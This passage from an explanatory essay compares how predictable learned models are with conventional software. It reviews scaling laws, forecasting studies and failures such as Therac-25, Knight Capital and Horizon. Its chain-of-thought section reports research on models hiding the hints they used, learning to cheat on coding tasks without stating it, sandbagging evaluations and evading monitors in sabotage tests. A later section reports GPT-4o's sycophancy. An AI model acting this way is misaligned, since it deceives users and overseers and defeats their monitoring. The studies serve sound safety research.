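This is a serious objection to any study that tries out translations until one fits. Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple translations, in practice linear ones, which use weighted sums. Sutter's group replies that this assumes models store information in a linear form, which needs evidence. A stronger defence is to fix the translation before the test. Lindsey's team named and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them. The Jacobian lens comes from average effects over unrelated texts, so nobody adjusted it to make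 the spider experiment succeed. If those patterns had been meaningless, swapping "spider" for "ant" would have been very unlikely to produce a 6.

Méloux's group suggests that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for cases like those already tested, where the surviving explanations agree. But people mostly want explanations for untested cases, where two circuits that have agreed so far may give different predictions.

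### The chain of thought as a trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like a trace in plain English that anyone can read without special tools. It can also cause the answer, since every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next forward pass.

A program's trace contains everything that affects the next step, but a model's chain of thought leaves out much of what each forward pass computes. For example, when Lindsey's group asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's writing, separately from learning to add.

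A model's reasoning can also mislead when it comes before the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right option was always (A). This made the models choose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did a similar experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint at the answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The hint was a cause of the change, because nothing else was different, but the reasoning that was supposed to show how the model reached its answer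 usually left it out.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

The best defence of the chain of thought rests on this variation. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to solve a long problem in a single forward pass, so the chain of thought is a better record of long plans than of small influences on easy answers. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that when a harmful task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the reasoning will tend to reveal it. In their experiments, models could hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions or repeated training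 against that monitor.

Developers can make a model's chain of thought a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a model's reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat on a coding task. When they penalised such statements during training, the model learned to cheat without writing them. That year, researchers from several organisations described monitoring the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" opportunity.

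OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol; its reasoning has become harder to read. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

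OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the results from Google DeepMind. It also reports that Astra is better behaved overall, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be because the chain of thought reveals less.

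A change in how companies build models could further weaken the chain of thought as a record of a model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass a model's internal values through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token, so more of the reasoning can happen without any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping the chain of thought readable.

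## How well forecasts of model behaviour have done

People often forecast the behaviour of learned models from records of past performance, without knowing why the models behave as they do. An insurer can likewise forecast how many of its customers will crash next year without knowing why any of them will.

How well people can forecast a model's behaviour depends on what they forecast. Suppose a shop's chat model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. If next week's 1,000 questions are like last week's, the shop's manager can expect about 880 to 920 correct answers. Unless she can tell which questions the model tends to get wrong, she knows only that it has a 90 per cent chance of answering the next customer's question correctly. The average is almost no guide to the worst answer of the year, which may be what worries her most.

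### Scaling laws

Forecasters have done best with a model's loss, which is its average error at predicting text. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in a text, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.30.

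A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because the next word is not always predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to the results.

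Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022. They had trained more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion weights, and they used the results to plan a larger model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

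Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens. N^0.3478 is then about 5,915 and D^0.3658 is about 27,740, which gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

This is roughly the loss of a model that always gives the right token a 14 per cent chance. Doubling both the weights and the data takes about four times as much computing power and lowers the predicted loss only to 1.94.

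Hoffmann's own constants give 1.92 for Chinchilla. The difference is small, but it affected the advice that developers took from the formula. For Chinchilla's computing budget, the original constants imply that about 70 training tokens per weight is best. The corrected ones imply about 20, in line with two other methods that Hoffmann's group had used. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to two causes. The fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Hoffmann's group also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. They reported one result so precisely that justifying the precision would have taken some 600,000 training runs, when they had probably done fewer than 500.

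So the mistakes were in an ordinary program and a rounded number, not in the behaviour of the networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found the original advice robust to changes in the details of the method. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

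### From loss to skill

People who use a model want correct answers, and a low loss doesn't guarantee them. Loss is an average over all tokens, while a skill may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the last digit of a sum. If a model goes from guessing that digit to always knowing it, its average loss falls by only 0.00023, which is too small to notice in a loss of 1.97.

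Skills can also improve suddenly when their parts improve gradually. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get every step right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of success is then the accuracy at each step multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
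| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model might have to get ten independent steps right to finish a task. If its accuracy at each step rises from 50 to 70 per cent, someone who scores only finished tasks would see almost no progress. But its success rate rises from about 11 to about 60 per cent when accuracy at each step goes from 80 to 95 per cent.

Researchers have argued about how many sudden improvements are of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed many tasks, including arithmetic, on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size, above which scores rose quickly.

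Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. If a test requires an exact match, a model that gets one digit of a long sum wrong scores the same as one that writes nonsense. When Schaeffer's group gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the scores rose smoothly with the size of the model. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

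Schaeffer's argument explains the shape of many of these curves, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. A customer who needs all ten steps done correctly can't use a partly correct result, so for her the improvement really is sudden. Predicting it requires knowing the steps in advance and forecasting the accuracy of each very precisely. If the forecast for each step is 95 per cent, plus or minus 2 points, the forecast for the whole ten-step task ranges from 48 to 74 per cent.

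Some irregular results remain even with better scoring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them (39 per cent), scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

The text that researchers use to measure the loss can reverse a comparison between models. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Small differences in the test also matter. On a set of common-sense questions, scores followed a clean curve in one study but changed direction in another, which offered fewer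 answer choices and differed in other details.

The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate. Some trends may have been missed only because the models were too similar. On one test of yes-or-no questions, a trend was invisible in one study but clear in another that covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may solve the problem.

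*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the later evidence and also finds that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. It adds a more encouraging finding from 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even when they differ in size or design. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a large model from a small one that has reached the same loss. But developers most want forecasts for losses that no model has reached yet, and for those they still have to extrapolate the curve.

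### Three passed tests

Often the forecaster has only a few tests that the system has passed, rather than a curve. In *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests reveal about conventional programs and about prompts, which are instructions in English that a language model carries out. They had a language model write ten programs and ten prompts for each of 70 small tasks, such as checking whether a phone number is valid, and ran all 1,400 on about 100 cases each. Most of the programs got either everything right or everything wrong. The prompts' success rates varied much more, and many prompts were nearly perfect.

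A calculation with invented figures illustrates how passing the same number of tests can justify more confidence in a program than in a prompt. Suppose half of all programs always work, 45 per cent never work and 5 per cent work half the time, while equal numbers of prompts work 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent of the time. A program and a prompt are picked at random, and each passes three tests. The program now has a 99 per cent chance of being one that always works, because the tests rule out all the programs that never work and most of those that work half the time. The prompt has only a 39 per cent chance, because most imperfect prompts that work 80 or 95 per cent of the time would also pass. The chance of failure on the next case is 0.6 per cent for the program and 9 per cent for the prompt.

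This is good evidence for an intuition many programmers have, but it applies to short programs. A wrong rule for recognising phone numbers usually gives wrong answers for nearly all inputs. But the refund program with 20 typed instead of 30 in line 1 fails on only 4 per cent of requests, so it would pass three random tests 88 per cent of the time. Large programs contain many conditions that seldom arise, and testing 100 cases would probably miss a fault that affects one case in 1,000.

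Zheng and colleagues also improved forecasts of how well a prompt will do. Their method starts with an estimate based on how similar prompts have done on similar tasks, then adjusts it as test results come in. It did better than methods that used no past results or treated all past results alike.

### Predicting a single answer

A model's average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, doesn't show which questions the model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict this from what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 and above, for features such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and a further measure recorded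 how hard each answer would be to guess.

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. In an example from the *Nature* version (Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model with 14 billion weights has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It gets 90.5 per cent right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with a typical demand of 2, and 13.3 per cent right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and 5.

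Zhou and colleagues trained a separate, much simpler program for each language model to predict, from a question's demands, the probability that the model would answer correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, which guessing would achieve half the time. They also measured the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

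| Type of question | Right question ranked higher | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| Questions from new tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

These predictions are useful because someone who knew only a model's average score would give every question the same probability and could not rank the questions. They also held up better on new benchmarks than those of a language model that the group had trained on the text of the questions.

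Even so, the predictor ranks one pair in four in the wrong order on a new benchmark. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the 20 benchmarks, which cover only some combinations of demands and include few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. Moving to new benchmarks reduced the predictor's accuracy most for models trained to reason at length, which people now most want to forecast.

Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will answer correctly with about 88 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o got 71 per cent of the questions right, so always predicting "correct" would be 71 per cent accurate for that model. The 2025 version of the paper also gives a figure of 88 per cent for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but it measures ranking rather than accuracy.

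*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of a model's internal values, taken before the model writes anything, can predict whether it will succeed. The model's internal measure of difficulty differs systematically from people's, so the questions people find easy are not reliably the ones the model will get right.

Asking a model to make the forecast works less well. In *RPRA* (2026), models predicted how a second model would grade their answers. The accuracy of these predictions varied greatly between sets of questions. Models trained to reason often did better, but the smaller models typically did no better than chance, and some did worse. The researchers thought it more promising to give each model a "report card" of its past results on different kinds of question.

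### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A company may test a model on a few thousand requests and then receive billions. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why counting failures doesn't help. A test of ordinary size will almost certainly find no cases of a behaviour, whether its probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoided this problem by measuring how likely each request was to produce the behaviour. When a model samples its tokens at random, even a request that it nearly always refuses has some chance of getting a forbidden answer. Researchers can calculate the chance of any particular answer by multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens, without waiting for the answer to appear.

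The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the probability p of the forbidden answer for each of, say, 1,000 requests.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
3. Plot -ln(-ln p) for these ten against the logarithm of how rare such a request is. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a larger number of requests.

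For example, suppose the line gives a probability of 0.0045 per cent for the riskiest request in 100 and 0.67 per cent for the riskiest in 1,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about -10 and -5, so each tenfold increase in requests halves the logarithm. The logarithm for the riskiest request in 10,000 should then be -2.5, a probability of 8 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 should have a probability of 29 per cent. A model that looked safe on 1,000 requests would probably not stay safe as the number of requests grew.

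Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample, not just its extremes, did worse. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for their method.

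A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The forecasts were less useful for deciding whether a cheap or an expensive model would find riskier requests for the same money. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

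Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or of a keyword in it, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the group sampled at least 100 answers to each request and counted any that contained useful information. The forecasts were still fairly accurate. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

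The method assumes that future requests will resemble those in the sample. Attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, so this assumption is weakest for the requests that could do the most harm. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the sample size, far short of the billions of requests that a popular model receives.

In this one respect, a model that samples at random is easier to forecast than a deterministic program. The program either fails on a given input or doesn't, so there are no near misses to extrapolate from. If the refund program with the wrong limit correctly refunds a kettle after 15 days, that result gives no sign that it will wrongly refuse one after 25, though reading line 1 of the program would reveal the error.

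### People reading code and people reading answers

Reading a program's code helps people predict its behaviour only if they read it correctly. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Dan Gopstein and colleagues collected tiny patterns from deliberately confusing C programs. In C, for example, a whole number that starts with a zero is in base eight, so a program told to print 013 prints 11. They asked 73 participants to work out by hand what short fragments would print, some containing one of the patterns and others doing the same thing more plainly. People made significantly more mistakes when the patterns were present. In a second experiment, with 43 participants and longer programs, removing the patterns made the programs easier to understand.

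These code fragments are deterministic, fully visible and only a few lines long, and programmers still wrongly predicted what they would do. But each mistake has a definite cause, and a programmer who looks it up can avoid repeating the mistake. Someone who learns the rule about leading zeros will read such numbers correctly from then on.

People who use a language model don't have such rules, so they generalise from its answers. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected nearly 19,000 judgements, across 79 tasks, about how seeing one answer changes what a person expects of the next. A person who can solve a hard algebra problem can nearly always add, and people expect the same of a model, but a model that solves the problem may still be unable to add.

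Vafa's group found that when mistakes have serious consequences, larger models can do worse than smaller ones on the questions that people choose to give them. People stop trusting a smaller model once they see its obvious mistakes, but a larger model gives so many impressive answers that they also trust it on questions where it fails.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how confident the model was.

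Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, measured people's feeling that they can predict a system separately from their ability to do so. Their questionnaire has six statements covering three aspects of the feeling: whether the person has seen enough of the system to know what it does, whether the system behaves consistently, and whether the person can tell what it will do next. In a first study with 200 people, answers on the three aspects were so closely correlated that a single overall score described them about as well as three separate scores. People may therefore not feel the difference between a random system and an unfamiliar one, even if they can define it.

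In a second study, another 200 people saw 20 short restaurant reviews, each labelled positive or negative by a program. They then predicted how the program would label new sentences. The program added up a score for each word, which led to some odd results, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. For some participants, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores.

The noise made people's predictions significantly worse, but people didn't feel that the program was any less predictable. They felt more able to predict the program when colouring showed the importance of each word than when a bar chart did, but their predictions were no better. The simple correlation between how able people felt and how well they predicted was close to zero (0.05), although a more flexible analysis found that people who felt more able did predict slightly better. People who trusted the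 program more predicted it less well.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that the participants relied on their own opinion of each sentence. People can tell that "Wasn't good" is a complaint, so they may assume that the program can too. The study used a very simple classifier, and only 50 people saw the noisy versions, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for a language model. But people also have opinions about what a chatbot could sensibly answer, and they may mistake those for knowledge of what it will write.

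### The expert record

Experts have tended to underestimate how well AI models will do on hard tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among the AI experts and 2035 among the superforecasters. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

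The institute's more recent panel of experts made a similar forecast about programming. When LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of problems from programming contests, appeared in 2025, the best models solved none of its Hard problems without tools. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14 per cent on these problems. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33 per cent on one set of them.

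That score doesn't settle whether the forecast was right. The benchmark's creators keep adding sets of problems from recent contests, and a model can do much worse on a later set, either because the problems are harder or because it couldn't have seen them in training. To judge the forecast fairly, we need a result on the set that the forecasters had in mind. But GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and a later one needs only half of GPT-5.2's score to exceed 14 per cent on that set.

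Two questions are a small sample, and they concern mathematics and programming contests, where models have improved especially fast. The experts' caution was reasonable given the evidence they had. Forecasters can extrapolate almost nothing from a score of zero, and by the ten-step calculation, a model that completes almost no tasks may need only a modest improvement to complete many.

Forecasts like these also depend on someone thinking to ask about the behaviour. An expert panel can estimate next year's score on a known benchmark, but emergent misalignment had no score to forecast before Betley's group ran its experiment, and the result surprised the researchers the group consulted.

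## What failures in use show about each kind of system

People usually discover a behaviour nobody thought to ask about when it causes a failure. Investigators then work backwards from the damage. They can establish that a chain of causes is possible, but not how common it is. In *Accidents, Normal*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B at a plant after an accident blame those conditions, but nobody studies the plants that had both and no accident. If 1,000 plants run with A and B for a year and one explodes, the yearly risk is one in 1,000, although a report on that one plant will make A and B seem very likely to cause an explosion.

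Hindsight also makes failures look easier to foresee than they were. Perrow describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that US government inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas leak. After the leak, they returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

### Perrow's classification of systems

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He classifies systems by how their parts interact and how much slack there is between them. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, the parts affect each other in the order people expect, so a failure in the middle of the line won't combine unexpectedly with one near the end. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, and trouble in one can then show up in the other. "Linear"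 here describes what people can anticipate, which is different from linear causality, since investigators can often trace the chain of causes in a complex system easily after an accident.

Coupling is tight when steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little chance to pause or find a substitute. A university is loosely coupled because another teacher can take over a class.

Perrow considers systems that are both complex and tightly coupled the most dangerous, because several small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. He calls this a system accident, and regards it as "normal" because it is inevitable in such systems, even if rare. Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thinks they are preventable.

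### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It could treat patients with a beam of electrons, or turn a much stronger electron beam into X-rays. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

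On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator setting up a radiation treatment typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining lines and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", and the display showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation instead of 202. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. He died five months later. Simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the 180 his doctor had prescribed.

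AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault. Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 themselves. Leveson and Turner report that the fault depended on how fast she typed. An AECL engineer who tried again couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to make the correction quickly.

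The program ran several tasks at once, and they shared variables:

1. When the operator had entered "x", one task took the settings for X-rays and began to adjust the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. To fill this time, it ran a short waiting routine several times. The routine was supposed to check whether the operator had changed anything, but it checked only while a certain flag was on.
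3. The routine turned the flag off at the end of its first run.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" during a later run, and the task didn't detect it.
5. Another task read the new letter and moved the parts in front of the beam to the position for electrons.

The beam now had its X-ray settings, but the equipment in front of it was in position for electrons. This is a race condition, like the one that made the shop's website lose count of its visitors. Each task looks sensible by itself, so to find the fault, someone reading the code would have had to consider an edit arriving at a particular moment in another task. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there. The fault became more likely as operators got faster with practice.

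Very few people could have noticed the fault in the code. One person had written the software over several years, with little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 10^11, without justifying the figure.

An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same error in its software, but it also had separate circuits that stopped the beam. At a training centre in Chicago, fuses on the Therac-20 blew whenever a new class of students started using it. A physicist there who had heard about Tyler eventually connected the blown fuses to the unusual ways students corrected their typing. The Therac-20's good safety record was therefore evidence about its circuits, not its software.

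Leveson and Turner think it can be misleading and dangerous to explain the accident only by step 3, where moving one instruction would have closed the gap, because the next accident is unlikely to happen in exactly the same way. Another patient received an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, because of a different fault. The program used a variable to show whether it still had to check the position of the equipment, and zero meant that it did not. It added 1 to this variable on every pass, but the variable could not exceed 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine skipped the check.

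### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described its failure in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). One of Knight's programs split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. An old part of this program, called Power Peg, worked roughly like this:

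```
while filled < ordered:
    send a small order
```

Here `filled` is the number of shares traded so far. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted the shares to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, if Power Peg ran, `filled` would not rise and the loop would never end, just as Hoare's division program never ends when the boxes hold zero mugs.

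In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and it eventually lost over $460 million. During the crisis, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, so the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

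Someone who read the new code would have found nothing wrong with it. The failure also required the change from 2005, the reused flag and the missed server, and a program's code doesn't show which servers someone forgot to update. The SEC points out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the loss. It also found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Even in hindsight, judging how good a warning they were requires knowing how often similar messages arrived on ordinary days.

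Knight's system was complex and tightly coupled, but its failure was not a system accident in Perrow's strict sense, because in those nobody does anything seriously wrong. The SEC listed many things that Knight did wrong, including having no control that compared the orders leaving the program with the orders coming in. Like the £100 limit on the shop's till, such a control would have worked even if nobody had foreseen the fault. No court tested the SEC's list, because Knight settled. It agreed to pay $12 million, according to the SEC, and neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

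### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches, used it to record their transactions. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. In 2019, in a case brought by Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters, the High Court found that defects in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls, as GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* recounts.

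Several faults could produce a false shortfall. In one, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, the screen froze while a user was confirming a delivery of cash, and each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again. This created a discrepancy of £24,000 at Dalmellington. A programmer who reads the code for confirming a delivery may well not think of a user repeatedly pressing a key on a frozen screen. But failure to foresee the faults explains only a small part of what happened, because Fujitsu's support staff came to know about some of them. The sub-postmasters could see neither the code nor Fujitsu's records of its errors.

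Perrow's chart of systems lists the post office as linear and loosely coupled. Horizon made it more complex by making branch accounts depend on a large computer network, but the coupling stayed loose. Months could pass between a shortfall and a trial, which left plenty of time to look for a software fault, but English law gave prosecutors little reason to look for one.

Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly before a court could rely on evidence from it. Computer Weekly reports that the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended presuming instead that computers work unless there is explicit evidence otherwise. The Post Office had told the commission in 1995 that prosecutions would be difficult without such a presumption. Parliament repealed section 69, and the presumption has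 applied since 2000, according to New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025). A defendant can rebut it, but a sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon usually had no way to show what had gone wrong.

The presumption is also misleading because software that is almost always right can still cause a large share of shortfalls. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 100,000. It is then right 99.999 per cent of the time and produces about five false shortfalls a year. If theft is equally rare, the software causes half of all shortfalls. A court hears only about branches with shortfalls, so it needs to know this share, which the system's general record doesn't reveal.

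In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on whether to change the presumption. The ministry accepts that Horizon showed the presumption's limits. In September 2026 the page for the call for evidence listed it as closed, without an outcome.

### The over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

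In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that ChatGPT users give replies in training. Suppose, with invented scores, that training rates each reply for quality and then adds its popularity multiplied by some weight. An honest reply gets 8 for quality and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. With a weight of 0.2, the honest reply wins by 8.8 to 7.8. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering one wins by 11.4 to 10.4. The preference switches at 0.4, so a modest change to the weight can reverse which reply training favours.

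OpenAI's real update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, and the company thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. The model had done well in OpenAI's tests before release. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. As with Knight's e-mails, it is hard to know how much weight the testers' remarks deserved without knowing how often testers feel the same about updates that turn out well.

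The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's fuller account to a good report on a service outage, but for a fault in the model's "personality". The account was similarly careful, but after an outage engineers can usually test the part they suspect by itself. OpenAI knew which training signals it had changed and how the model behaved afterwards, and it inferred that the changes had led to the behaviour.

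### Faults in the software around Claude

Some of a learned model's failures do not come from its weights. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three bugs in the software and hardware settings that the company used to run the models.

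One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected under 1 per cent of requests to one model at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed the work raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another bug put stray characters into replies, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes dropped the most probable token when the system was selecting the most likely next tokens. This happened only with certain batch sizes and settings, and switching on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear.

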